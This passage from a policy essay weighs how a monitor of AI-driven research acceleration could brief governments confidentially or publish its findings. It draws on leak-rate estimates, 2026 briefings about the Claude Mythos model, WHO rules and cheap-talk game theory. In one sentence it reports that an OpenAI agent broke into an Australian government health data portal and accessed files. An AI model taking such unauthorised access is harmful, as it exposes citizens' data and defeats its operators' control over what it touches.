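The monitor also has to consider how much harm a leak would do. Suppose a confidential briefing is worth 10 if it stays secret and 3 if it leaks, while publication is worth 8. A leak is worth less than publication because the news comes out late, incomplete and without the monitor's explanation. If *L* is the chance of a leak, a confidential briefing is worth 10 − 7*L* on average, which is more than 8 only when *L* is below 2/7, or about 29%. The monitor can therefore brief at most 16 recipients for a month.

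All these inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. It also depends on how long the secret has to last.

| Chance that a recipient leaks in a month | Most recipients, secret lasts 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67 | 22 | 5 |
| 2% | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| 5% | 6 | 2 | 0 |

These limits apply to the number of people, not organisations. If every official the monitor briefs tells four colleagues, the monitor can brief only three officials under a limit of 16 people.

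Leaks also aren't independent, because some secrets are more tempting to leak than others. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be dull, so that nobody leaks it, or tempting, so that each recipient has a 4% chance of leaking it each month. The average chance per recipient is still 2%, but the chance that a secret shared with 40 people gets out within a month falls from 55% to 40%. If a monitor already knows its secret is tempting, however, the chance is 80%. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is probably that kind of secret.

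Real secrets have sometimes lasted far longer than a 2% rate would allow. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated leak rates from three secrets that eventually came out: internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. At each rate in the table, the secret would have had an even chance of lasting as long as it did.

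| Secret | People who could have known | Years before exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

A rate of 2% a month is about 21.5% a year, almost 900 times the FBI rate and more than 50,000 times the NSA rate. Even at the FBI rate, the chance of a leak among 150 recipients would be less than 4% in a year. The journal later published a correction to Grimes's treatment of secrets whose number of holders changes over time, but the rates above assume a constant number.

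Grimes's rates probably understate the risk that a confidential warning would leak. He counted everyone who could have known, but most of the NSA's 30,000 staff may have known nothing about the programme. People who hide their own wrongdoing also risk punishment if they talk, while an official who hears about a danger may feel a duty to warn others. The rates are also uncertain because they come from only three cases and differ by a factor of 60.

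### Two disclosures in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury to warn them about cyber risks from Claude Mythos. The meeting stayed out of the news for two days. Unnamed sources then described it to the press and identified five of the bankers who attended, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). A Treasury spokesperson confirmed the meeting on 10 April, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*.

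If each person had a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a month, the chance of a leak from five bankers within two days would be less than 1%. Even with forty people, including aides and officials, it would be only about 5%. The invented rate was therefore probably much too low for this meeting, or those present didn't regard the meeting as much of a secret. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported that anyone had promised to keep quiet, and the danger was already public. Axios had published *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) on the day of the meeting.

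The press reports revealed that the meeting had taken place, who had attended and roughly why, but gave few details of what the officials had told the bankers. In June, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) added that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money. A leak can therefore tell the public that officials are worried long before people learn what the officials are worried about.

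Accounts also differed on why Anthropic had restricted the model. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on television that the company had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own precaution, citing concerns that Mythos could expose unknown security flaws. Both accounts could be true, because the company had briefed senior officials before the release.

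A more dramatic disclosure followed on 11 June, when Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* describes Warner's source as a private briefing about an authorised test. The date of the briefing isn't public, but the test was part of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos in April. Warner therefore probably spoke publicly within about nine weeks of the briefing.

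Warner wanted Congress to require testing of advanced models before release, and the story supported his case. The story became less accurate as it spread. The Economist quoted him correctly on 14 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* then misreported "our classified systems" as the NSA's own. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, social media posts described an authorised test as a breach that the NSA had confirmed.

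Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said on 21 June that the quotation shouldn't be read literally and that he should have added caveats. Two days later, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The correction took twelve days and came anonymously because those who knew the results couldn't or wouldn't discuss them.

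Publication doesn't prevent distortion either, and much of this distortion happened after accurate press coverage. But a monitor that publishes can say from the start what its evidence doesn't show, and readers can check the original text. After Warner's remark, they had no report to check. A leaked warning of AI acceleration could be distorted in the same way if "research is moving nearly twice as fast" became "AI is now building itself".

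Both cases concerned cyber capability, and in each, the disclosure came from people who had a reason to talk or little reason not to. Nobody knows how many confidential AI briefings have stayed secret, so these two cases can't show how often such briefings leak.

### Trading on advance knowledge

Recipients can also misuse a secret without telling anyone. News that AI is accelerating could move the share prices of chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers, so anyone who hears it early could profit by trading on it.

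In early 2020, US senators received closed briefings on the new coronavirus while share prices were still rising. On 13 February, Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.72 million. Prices began to fall sharply about a week later. The sales became public in March, along with trades by or on behalf of Senators Kelly Loeffler, Dianne Feinstein and James Inhofe. All four denied wrongdoing, and Burr said he had relied only on public news.

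The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that the ban on insider trading applies to members of Congress. But the Justice Department closed its inquiries into the other three senators in May 2020 and its inquiry into Burr in January 2021, all without charges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended its investigation of Burr two years later and took no action. These outcomes don't establish that anyone traded on a secret briefing, but they show how hard that would be to prove. Plenty of alarming news about the virus was public by February 2020, so an investigator would have had to show that a senator had acted on something else. A recipient who sold shares after a warning of AI acceleration could similarly point to published benchmarks.

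A briefing may also have been worthless to traders if newspapers had already reported everything important in it. Even then, the suspicion could damage the monitor, because the public would wonder who had benefited from its secrecy.

Trading on a secret can reveal it. Stanford University (2026) reports an example from Kristin Johnson, a former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets. Bets on oil spiked shortly before President Trump announced a strike on Iranian infrastructure on 23 March. Johnson thought the spike suggested that someone had known in advance, and that AI had helped other traders notice the bets quickly. If a few recipients bought chip shares after a briefing, traders who had never heard of the monitor could react to those purchases within minutes.

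US law already restricts selective disclosure by listed companies. Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, a company that gives important non-public information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, must also give it to the public. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, and promptly if it was accidental. "Promptly" generally means within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the mistake or before the next day's trading, whichever is later.

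The rule allows some confidential warnings. It doesn't cover disclosures to a regulator acting as a regulator, and it exempts recipients who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, or who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. A listed laboratory could therefore tell a government about acceleration in its research without telling the market. If it gave the same briefing to fund managers, it would have to publish the information unless they agreed to keep it confidential. Even if they agreed, insider-trading law would limit what they could do with it.

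Regulation FD doesn't normally apply to an independent monitor such as METR, because a monitor doesn't issue the shares being traded. A monitor could still adopt similar rules. It could ask each recipient to agree in writing not to trade or pass the information on, keep a list of recipients, and decide in advance to publish as soon as the information reaches anyone not on the list. Publishing quickly after a leak would bring the leak's value closer to that of publication. If this raised the leak's value from 3 to 6, the monitor in the example could brief up to 34 recipients instead of 16.

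### Why sources share more with those who keep secrets

Despite these risks, confidentiality can give a monitor evidence it wouldn't otherwise receive. A government that discovers another country's secret nuclear site, for example, may want to expose it but fear revealing a spy or a surveillance method. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that an international organisation can solve this problem if it can examine and act on intelligence without spreading it.

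Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency became better at protecting intelligence in the 1990s, after inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's nuclear programme they had missed. Carnegie and Carson collected new data on the intelligence that states gave the agency and analysed all cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that better protection led states to share more intelligence, and that fewer suspected nuclear facilities followed.

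The sharing result fits the mechanism well, because a state that worries about its sources has good reason to prefer an agency that can protect them. The decline in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy, because the Cold War had just ended and the IAEA was gaining wider powers of inspection. Either change could have discouraged new nuclear projects.

AI laboratories face a similar problem with trade secrets, because a rival could use their training methods, experiment logs and measurements of unreleased models to catch up. If METR had refused to let Anthropic redact its report, the company might have shown METR much less.

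This changes the comparison between secrecy and publication, because a monitor that can't keep secrets may have little worth publishing. If such a monitor would hold only weak evidence, publication might be worth 6 instead of 8. If the other values stay the same, confidential briefing is then the better choice as long as the chance of a leak is below 4/7, which allows up to 41 recipients if each has a 2% chance of leaking per month. But a leak may persuade laboratories to withhold their data next time. If that lowers the value of a leak from 3 to 0 while publication is still worth 8, the limit falls from 16 recipients to 11.

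A monitor can protect trade secrets without hiding its conclusion. A laboratory's rivals could learn a lot from its training methods, but much less from a statement that its research has sped up by a factor of 1.9. The monitor can share the methods only with the few people who need to check them, then tell a larger group, or everyone, what those people found. Fewer people can then leak the most sensitive material, but outsiders have to take more of the evidence on trust.

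The comparison with nuclear intelligence is imperfect because states gave the IAEA evidence about other countries, whereas laboratories mostly give monitors evidence about themselves. A government that reports a rival's hidden reactor wants the agency to act, but a laboratory that reports its own acceleration may bring regulation on itself. Confidentiality may therefore not be enough to make a laboratory share unfavourable evidence, since the laboratory could still fear being slowed down even if it no longer feared helping competitors.

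Carnegie and Carson also warn that sharing information in secret gives well-informed states subtle influence, because they choose which violations the agency hears about. A laboratory could influence a monitor in the same way by sharing records from teams where AI had made little difference and withholding those from teams where it had made a lot. Outsiders would have more trouble noticing the gaps because they would have less public evidence for comparison.

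## Choosing which governments to include

A monitor that fears leaks has to leave most governments out of a confidential briefing. In 2026 Anthropic, and then the US government, made a similar choice about Claude Mythos, a model that was good at finding security flaws. The dispute did not concern evidence of acceleration, but it shows that a government can end up controlling such a list and that the list can change quickly.

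### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In April, Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to 12 large US technology companies and to 40 other organisations that it didn't name. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the institute published its assessment the following Monday. The institute found a significant leap over earlier models but couldn't say whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems.

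The rest of Europe knew much less. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about their contacts with Anthropic, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks.

| April 2026 | Could test Mythos | Had discussed it with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes |
| Germany's BSI | No | Yes |
| Seven other national agencies | No | None confirmed it |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | No | Declined to say |
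| The European Commission's AI Office | No | In contact with Anthropic, but didn't say whether about Mythos |

Some of the seven agencies probably had neither access to the model nor a briefing on it. heise's *Anthropic* reports that European authorities had to rely on the media and on conversations with American colleagues. Once the British institute published its assessment, any government could read an independent account of the model, though it still couldn't run its own tests. According to heise, the EU couldn't compel Anthropic to do more because its AI rules cover only models on the European market.

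The European Commission negotiated for weeks over access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported on 28 May that Commission officials were about to visit San Francisco to ask for access. By 1 June, Anthropic had decided to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU agency to use the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

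On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including employees of American companies, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later. On 26 June, Anthropic said the government would let it release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

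Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand share intelligence closely with the United States, but the June ban surprised them too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that their agencies and banks lost access without warning, though allies kept the April version. Chatham House writes that the EU lost its newly offered access within days. Both accounts can be right if the EU's offer included Mythos 5.

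In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Officials wanted time to secure American systems first. One said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the British institute's director told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The two statements are compatible if American testers saw Astra first.

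The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the White House had since decided to let developers give the British institute early access again. Neither the White House nor the two companies had confirmed this when the article appeared.

Anthropic drew up the list in April, but by June the US government could overrule it. A monitor that relies on data from American laboratories might also need US government consent before briefing the UK government or the EU. Publishing the evidence may give the monitor more freedom, because US export rules generally exempt published information.

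The official reason for the September request applies less to a warning of acceleration. A foreign government with access to Mythos could use it to attack American systems before anyone had repaired them, but learning that research is moving 1.9 times as fast wouldn't give it that ability. The warning would also give it information it couldn't get from access to the model. A monitor could therefore tell many governments about acceleration even while developers restricted their models to a few.

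### The argument for a short list

The case for briefing only a few governments rests on four premises:

1. A warning is useful only to a government that can affect how fast AI develops.
2. Only a few governments can.
3. Each extra government makes a leak more likely.
4. The harm from that extra risk outweighs what the extra government could contribute.

A government that can't slow AI development may still be able to protect its own citizens. It can repair hospital computers, postpone giving AI agents access to its tax records, or prepare for job losses. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal and gained access to files. Australian officials disclosed this in September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. None of the leading developers is Australian, so a list of governments chosen for their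 influence over those developers would probably leave Australia out.

The number of governments with influence also depends on what counts as influence. Only the United States and China could order most of the leading developers to slow down. The governments of other countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment can't stop a training run that is already under way, but they could limit how much computing power developers have a year or two later. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Japan supplies essential chipmaking equipment and materials, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory.

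Countries that host data centres may have influence sooner. Chatham House mentions US-backed projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. A developer could evade a slowdown by moving its training to a country whose government hasn't been told why it should object. In November, the US government began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres there, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, so Washington would have to restrain those companies itself or ask the host countries for help and tell them why.

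A secret is easier to keep when fewer people know it, but the number of governments briefed is a poor guide to how many people will know. A small country might send one minister, while a large one might circulate the warning among several agencies. The two Mythos disclosures in the previous section came from briefings inside the United States rather than from a minor ally. A government also can't easily keep evidence of acceleration among its own nationals, because laboratories employ researchers from many countries. IBTimes UK quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University as arguing that enforcing the June ban on foreign nationals would amount to stopping the affected companies' research.

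The fourth premise can be checked with the invented values from the leak example. A confidential briefing is worth 10 if it stays secret and 3 if it leaks, and publication is worth 8. Suppose five people in each government learn the secret, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it within a month.

| Governments briefed | Chance of a leak in a month | Average value of the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.3 |
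| 2 | 18% | 8.7 |
| 3 | 26% | 8.2 |
| 4 | 33% | 7.7 |
| 8 | 55% | 6.1 |

If extra governments add nothing to the briefing's value, the monitor should brief only one, and publishing would be better than briefing four or more. But a fourth government is worth including if it raises the briefing's value by at least 0.5, which is 5% of what the briefing is worth when it stays secret. A country that supplies chipmaking machines might well add that much. The loss from adding another government also shrinks as the list grows, because a leak becomes likely anyway. It is about 0.7 for the first government and 0.3 for the ninth. If the list has already grown to eight, the monitor therefore has only a weak reason to exclude a ninth, and a stronger reason to publish.

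Excluded governments may also have to vote on the response. Even if all five permanent members of the UN Security Council agree, a resolution needs at least four more votes from the ten elected members. Most EU laws need the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A government that first hears the evidence when someone asks for its vote has little time to check it and may suspect that others have already settled the matter. This matters less if Washington and Beijing can reach an agreement on their own, because they wouldn't need anyone else's vote.

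These objections suggest that a monitor should choose governments by what each could do with the warning, though it need not brief them all. By that criterion, the Netherlands might take priority over several closer allies of the monitor's own government.

### What excluded governments can infer

A government that hears nothing from the monitor can still watch those that do. Suppose that it initially puts the probability of strong evidence of acceleration at 10%. It knows that briefed governments take emergency steps 80% of the time when the evidence is strong and 10% of the time when it is weak. In 100 such situations, the evidence is strong in 10, and the briefed governments act in 8 of these. It is weak in the other 90, and they act in 9. An outsider that sees emergency steps is therefore looking at one of 17 situations, 8 of which involve strong evidence:

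P(strong | steps) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 47%

If it sees no steps, its estimate falls to 2.4%. The briefing has changed its beliefs either way, without anyone telling it anything.

The inference is weaker if governments often take the same steps for other reasons. They might, for example, move AI laboratories onto secure sites because of spying. If governments take such steps 40% of the time when evidence of acceleration is weak, seeing them raises the outsider's estimate only to 18%. If the outsider notices emergency steps just half the time, seeing none lowers its estimate to 6.6% instead of 2.4%.

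How much an outsider learns from seeing several governments act depends on whether they decided independently. If two governments hear the same evidence, decide independently, and both act, the outsider's estimate rises to 88%. If they agreed on their response at a joint briefing, the second government's action adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 47%. An outsider that doesn't know about the joint briefing could easily become overconfident.

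Even a correct estimate that the evidence has a 47% chance of being strong may not help the outsider choose what to do. It doesn't know which laboratories are accelerating, how fast, or whether the briefed governments are trying to slow AI down or get ahead. If it acts whenever its estimate exceeds 40%, it will act on weak evidence in 9 of 17 situations. If it requires 60%, it will do nothing in the 8 situations where the evidence is strong. A briefed government could examine the evidence and perhaps avoid both mistakes.

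Excluding governments can also encourage the race the monitor hoped to slow. After the June ban, the former British security minister Tom Tugendhat predicted that every nation would ask what it needed "to achieve sovereignty", according to IBTimes UK. Some governments might build data centres or support their own developers. Withholding information can also raise suspicion, as it did when missing American fission papers led a Soviet physicist to suspect secret work.

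An excluded government does better when it can find the details elsewhere. Taiwan isn't a member of the World Health Organization (WHO), but on 31 December 2019 it began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan after an official read Chinese doctors' warnings online. The doctors had described an illness like SARS, so Taiwan knew what to look for. Few outsiders could find comparable details about an unreleased AI model.

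### Telling every government in confidence

Article 11 of the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, requires the WHO to send governments the information they need to respond to a health risk. The WHO must do this in confidence and as soon as possible, and it does not always inform the public as well.

The rule also protects governments that report outbreaks. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event might be an international emergency. The WHO can use the report to check the event and offer help. But unless the reporting government agrees, the WHO can't make the report generally available to other governments until one of these conditions holds:

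- The WHO has declared an international emergency.
- It has confirmed that the disease or contamination is spreading between countries.
- Control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, or the affected country can't carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international measures.

The WHO must also consult the affected country about releasing the information. Once other governments have it, the WHO may publish it if some information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

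Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments kept the duty to consult the affected country but created a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, which also counts as an international emergency and so allows the WHO to share what a government has reported. The United States rejected the amendments and left the WHO in January 2026, so this model has lost the support of the country with the most influence over AI development.

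On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China noticed a public statement from Wuhan's health authority about the outbreak there. The WHO asked China for confirmation the next day and received a reply on 3 January. On 5 January, it informed all member states through a secure website and published a notice the same day, so governments had almost no head start on the public. It declared an international emergency on 30 January. An independent panel on the pandemic later described February 2020 as a lost month, because many governments still waited to see what would happen even though all of them had been warned.

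The panel recommended in 2021 that the WHO should be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval. The 2024 amendments didn't include this proposal. The WHO still has some independence, because the confidentiality rule doesn't cover unofficial reports. In September 2019, after Tanzania denied having any Ebola cases, the WHO published a notice about a suspected Ebola death there and said that the authorities hadn't shared clinical details or test results.

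Governments may hesitate to report because others can punish them for it. In November 2021, South Africa announced that its scientists had found the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries banned flights from the region. A laboratory that reports its acceleration could likewise become the first target of new restrictions, while rivals that disclose less continue their work.

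A monitor of AI acceleration could likewise send every government its estimate, the reasons for its confidence and the steps it recommends, while withholding a laboratory's training methods. It could also announce in advance when it would publish, for example once other governments could see that one had taken emergency steps. Outsiders would then get the details when they would otherwise have to guess.

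The message wouldn't stay secret for long. If only one person in each of 196 governments knew, and each had a 2% chance of leaking it in a month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be 98%. Confidentiality on this scale provides at most a little time to prepare, so the monitor should send only what it would accept being made public. Unlike the WHO, it would also have no treaty obliging governments to report to it.

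### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are the smallest group of governments that could restrain most leading developers. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in New York led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

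On 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let the two sides alert each other to serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But governments can announce a channel long before it is ready to use. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the agreement defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

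Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

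Acceleration would fit awkwardly into a channel for incidents, because research can double in speed without a distinct event to report, such as an AI agent breaking into a power company. The governments would need to agree on a trigger, such as an estimated speedup of more than a factor of two from a method that both accept. They would also have to expect the news to do more good than harm, because one side might respond to signs of acceleration in the other by racing harder, as in the race models.

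The US and Chinese governments may not know enough to send a warning. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin argue that companies in both countries don't yet provide the information that the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no central institute for AI safety. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. But Lee and Hedlin note that the task force isn't a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable. Even then, a duty to report security incidents might not cover acceleration.

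An independent monitor could fill part of this gap by giving both governments the same report at the same time. Each would then know what the other had heard without having to trust its rival's account. The monitor would still need access to Chinese laboratories, or its report would describe only one side of the race. Everyone else, including the British institute and the suppliers of chipmaking equipment, would have to infer what the two governments knew.

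### The Security Council and trusted partners

The UN Security Council includes both countries and thirteen others. Altman and Amodei briefed it on 23 September (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*, 2026). According to CNA, they warned about increasingly powerful AI and urged governments to work together. News outlets reported the warning within a day, so the briefing shows how AI developers can address many governments publicly, but it doesn't show how well the Council keeps secrets.

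The UN Security Council can meet in private and invite outsiders to speak. A monitor that briefed it this way would reach the American, Chinese, British, French and Russian governments together, and each would see the others receive the warning. But the elected seats rotate without regard to countries' roles in AI. In September 2026, Latvia, Liberia and Panama had seats, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea did not.

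Any permanent member can also veto a binding response. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" that same week, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In Shenzhen two months later, he still opposed any "globalist regulation", VOA reports. The Council could still help governments learn the same facts at the same time, even if it couldn't agree on how to respond.

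The Group of Seven (G7), made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, has discussed a narrower "trusted partners" arrangement, which would give selected countries access to the most advanced AI. Chatham House describes attempts in June to renegotiate such a scheme and warns that it would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. The US release of Mythos 5 later that month also went to "trusted" organisations, all of them American. The September request delayed access for Britain, one of America's closest allies, until the reported reversal in October.

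The G7 members already share intelligence, and they include Japan, an important supplier of chipmaking equipment. But a G7 briefing on acceleration would leave out China, so members might refuse to slow down for fear that Chinese developers wouldn't. The briefing would also be unreliable if one member could suspend the others without notice, as the United States did in June. Members could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance that nobody may withdraw a warning once the monitor has issued it, even if governments can still withdraw access to models.

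A trusted partner can also help outsiders by publishing what it learns. The British institute did this in April, when its assessment gave agencies across Europe their first independent account of Mythos. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted Britain to go further and act as one of the "honest brokers" between nations on AI. He promoted the institute at the UN General Assembly the same week Politico reported the White House's request. To warn of acceleration, such a broker would need permission to see data from laboratories in other countries and to publish at least its conclusions, and in September Britain could not grant itself either permission.

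## Keeping confidential warnings credible and accountable

An honest broker also has to convince each government that it told the others the same thing. That is hard for a sender that hasn't committed to a reporting rule. A laboratory, for example, could tell a regulator that its research is moving at the usual pace and tell investors that it is moving twice as fast. If both expect this, neither will believe the laboratory.

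### How a second audience changes what a sender says

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes when a sender will be honest with two recipients. Cheap talk means claims that nobody can check and that don't themselves reduce the sender's payoff. The sender knows which of two states is true, and each recipient acts on what it believes. Neither recipient's payoff depends on what the other does, so the model covers honesty but not coordination.

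The sender gains or loses something with each recipient by telling the truth instead of a lie that the recipient would believe. It can be honest with a recipient in private only if it doesn't lose by telling the truth in either state. In public it has to tell both recipients the same thing, so its total gain or loss in each state is the sum across the two recipients, and it can be honest if neither total is negative.

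Suppose a laboratory knows whether AI is speeding up its research. Whatever the truth, it would like investors to believe that AI is speeding up the work and a regulator to believe that it isn't.

| What the laboratory gains by telling the truth | Investors alone | Regulator alone | Both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration is real | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Acceleration is not real | −1 | 3 | 2 |

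If the laboratory spoke only to investors, it would claim acceleration even when there was none, so investors would ignore the claim. If it spoke only to the regulator, it would deny acceleration even when it was real, and the regulator would ignore the denial. If it made a false claim in public, it would gain 1 from investors but lose 3 by giving the regulator a needless reason to step in. It would also lose more than it gained from a false public denial. The laboratory therefore does best by telling the truth in public, and both audiences can believe what it says.

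Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their examples are a firm that wants a high bond rating but low wage demands from its union, and a politician who wants votes from both liberals and conservatives. Mutual discipline works only if telling the truth is worth enough to the speaker. If each 3 in the table were a 1 and each −1 were a −3, the laboratory would lie in public as well.

Reporting publicly can also remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose a government institute reports to its minister and gains 2 if the minister learns the truth, whether or not acceleration is real. If acceleration is real and foreign rivals find out, they will race harder, and the institute loses 3. If it is not real and rivals know that, they have less reason to race, and the institute gains 1.

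| What the institute gains by telling the truth | Minister alone | Rivals alone | Both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration is real | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Acceleration is not real | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The minister can rely on what the institute tells her in private, but she learns nothing from its public denials, because it would deny acceleration publicly even if it had found it. If she thinks acceleration is 50% likely and would act only at 60%, she does nothing after a public denial, although a private warning would have led her to act. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They mention letters of recommendation, which referees may write less honestly if the candidate will read them, and summit meetings, where leaders who negotiate in public may only posture.

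The outcome depends on the size of the conflict. If the rivals' response lowered the institute's payoff by only 1, the public total would be positive in both states. The institute would then be honest in public, and the rivals would learn something they could not have believed if told privately.

In this model, a sender that is honest with each recipient in private is also honest in public. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) similarly finds that when the truth can take any value along a scale, as the speed of AI research can, public messages can inform both recipients if private ones can. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) found exceptions when the sender has three possible types, so the rule may fail for a monitor that has to distinguish slow, fast and runaway progress.

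A joint closed briefing for the regulator and the investors would discipline the laboratory as effectively as a press release, because both would hear the same message. Separate briefings would not have this effect unless the regulator and the investors told each other what they had heard.

### Silence and proof

Publicity can make a laboratory's statements honest without giving it a reason to make them. Suppose investors invest if they think acceleration is at least 40% likely, the regulator intervenes only if it thinks the probability is above 60%, and both initially put it at 50%. If the laboratory says nothing, investors invest and the regulator doesn't intervene. In the first table, that outcome is worth 3 to the laboratory in either state, compared with 2 for an honest public statement. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who keeps two employees by not saying which of them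 will be promoted. Mutual discipline may therefore need a rule requiring laboratories to report.

A laboratory can sometimes prove its claims, for instance by letting an evaluator inspect its training records. *Lobbying with two audiences* shows that mutual discipline disappears when a sender can prove what it says, and that the sender may reveal everything to each recipient in private but not in public. A likely reason is that recipients treat missing proof as a bad sign. Investors who see no records assume that research isn't accelerating, and a regulator that sees none assumes it is, so the laboratory has a reason to show the records to each of them. In public, investors and the regulator can't draw opposite conclusions from the same silence, and a laboratory with enough to gain from a misunderstanding may keep the records closed. In these cases the sender always prefers public communication,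 so a laboratory that will discuss its progress only in public isn't necessarily being open.

### Honesty in the laboratory

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the theory with 48 Princeton students. The sender saw whether the state was heads or tails and announced "Heads" or "Tails", truthfully or not. Each recipient then chose between two actions. Participants first played 18 rounds in pairs, changing partners and roles, and then played in groups of three in which both recipients saw the same message. Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so the researchers could measure the effect of adding a second recipient.

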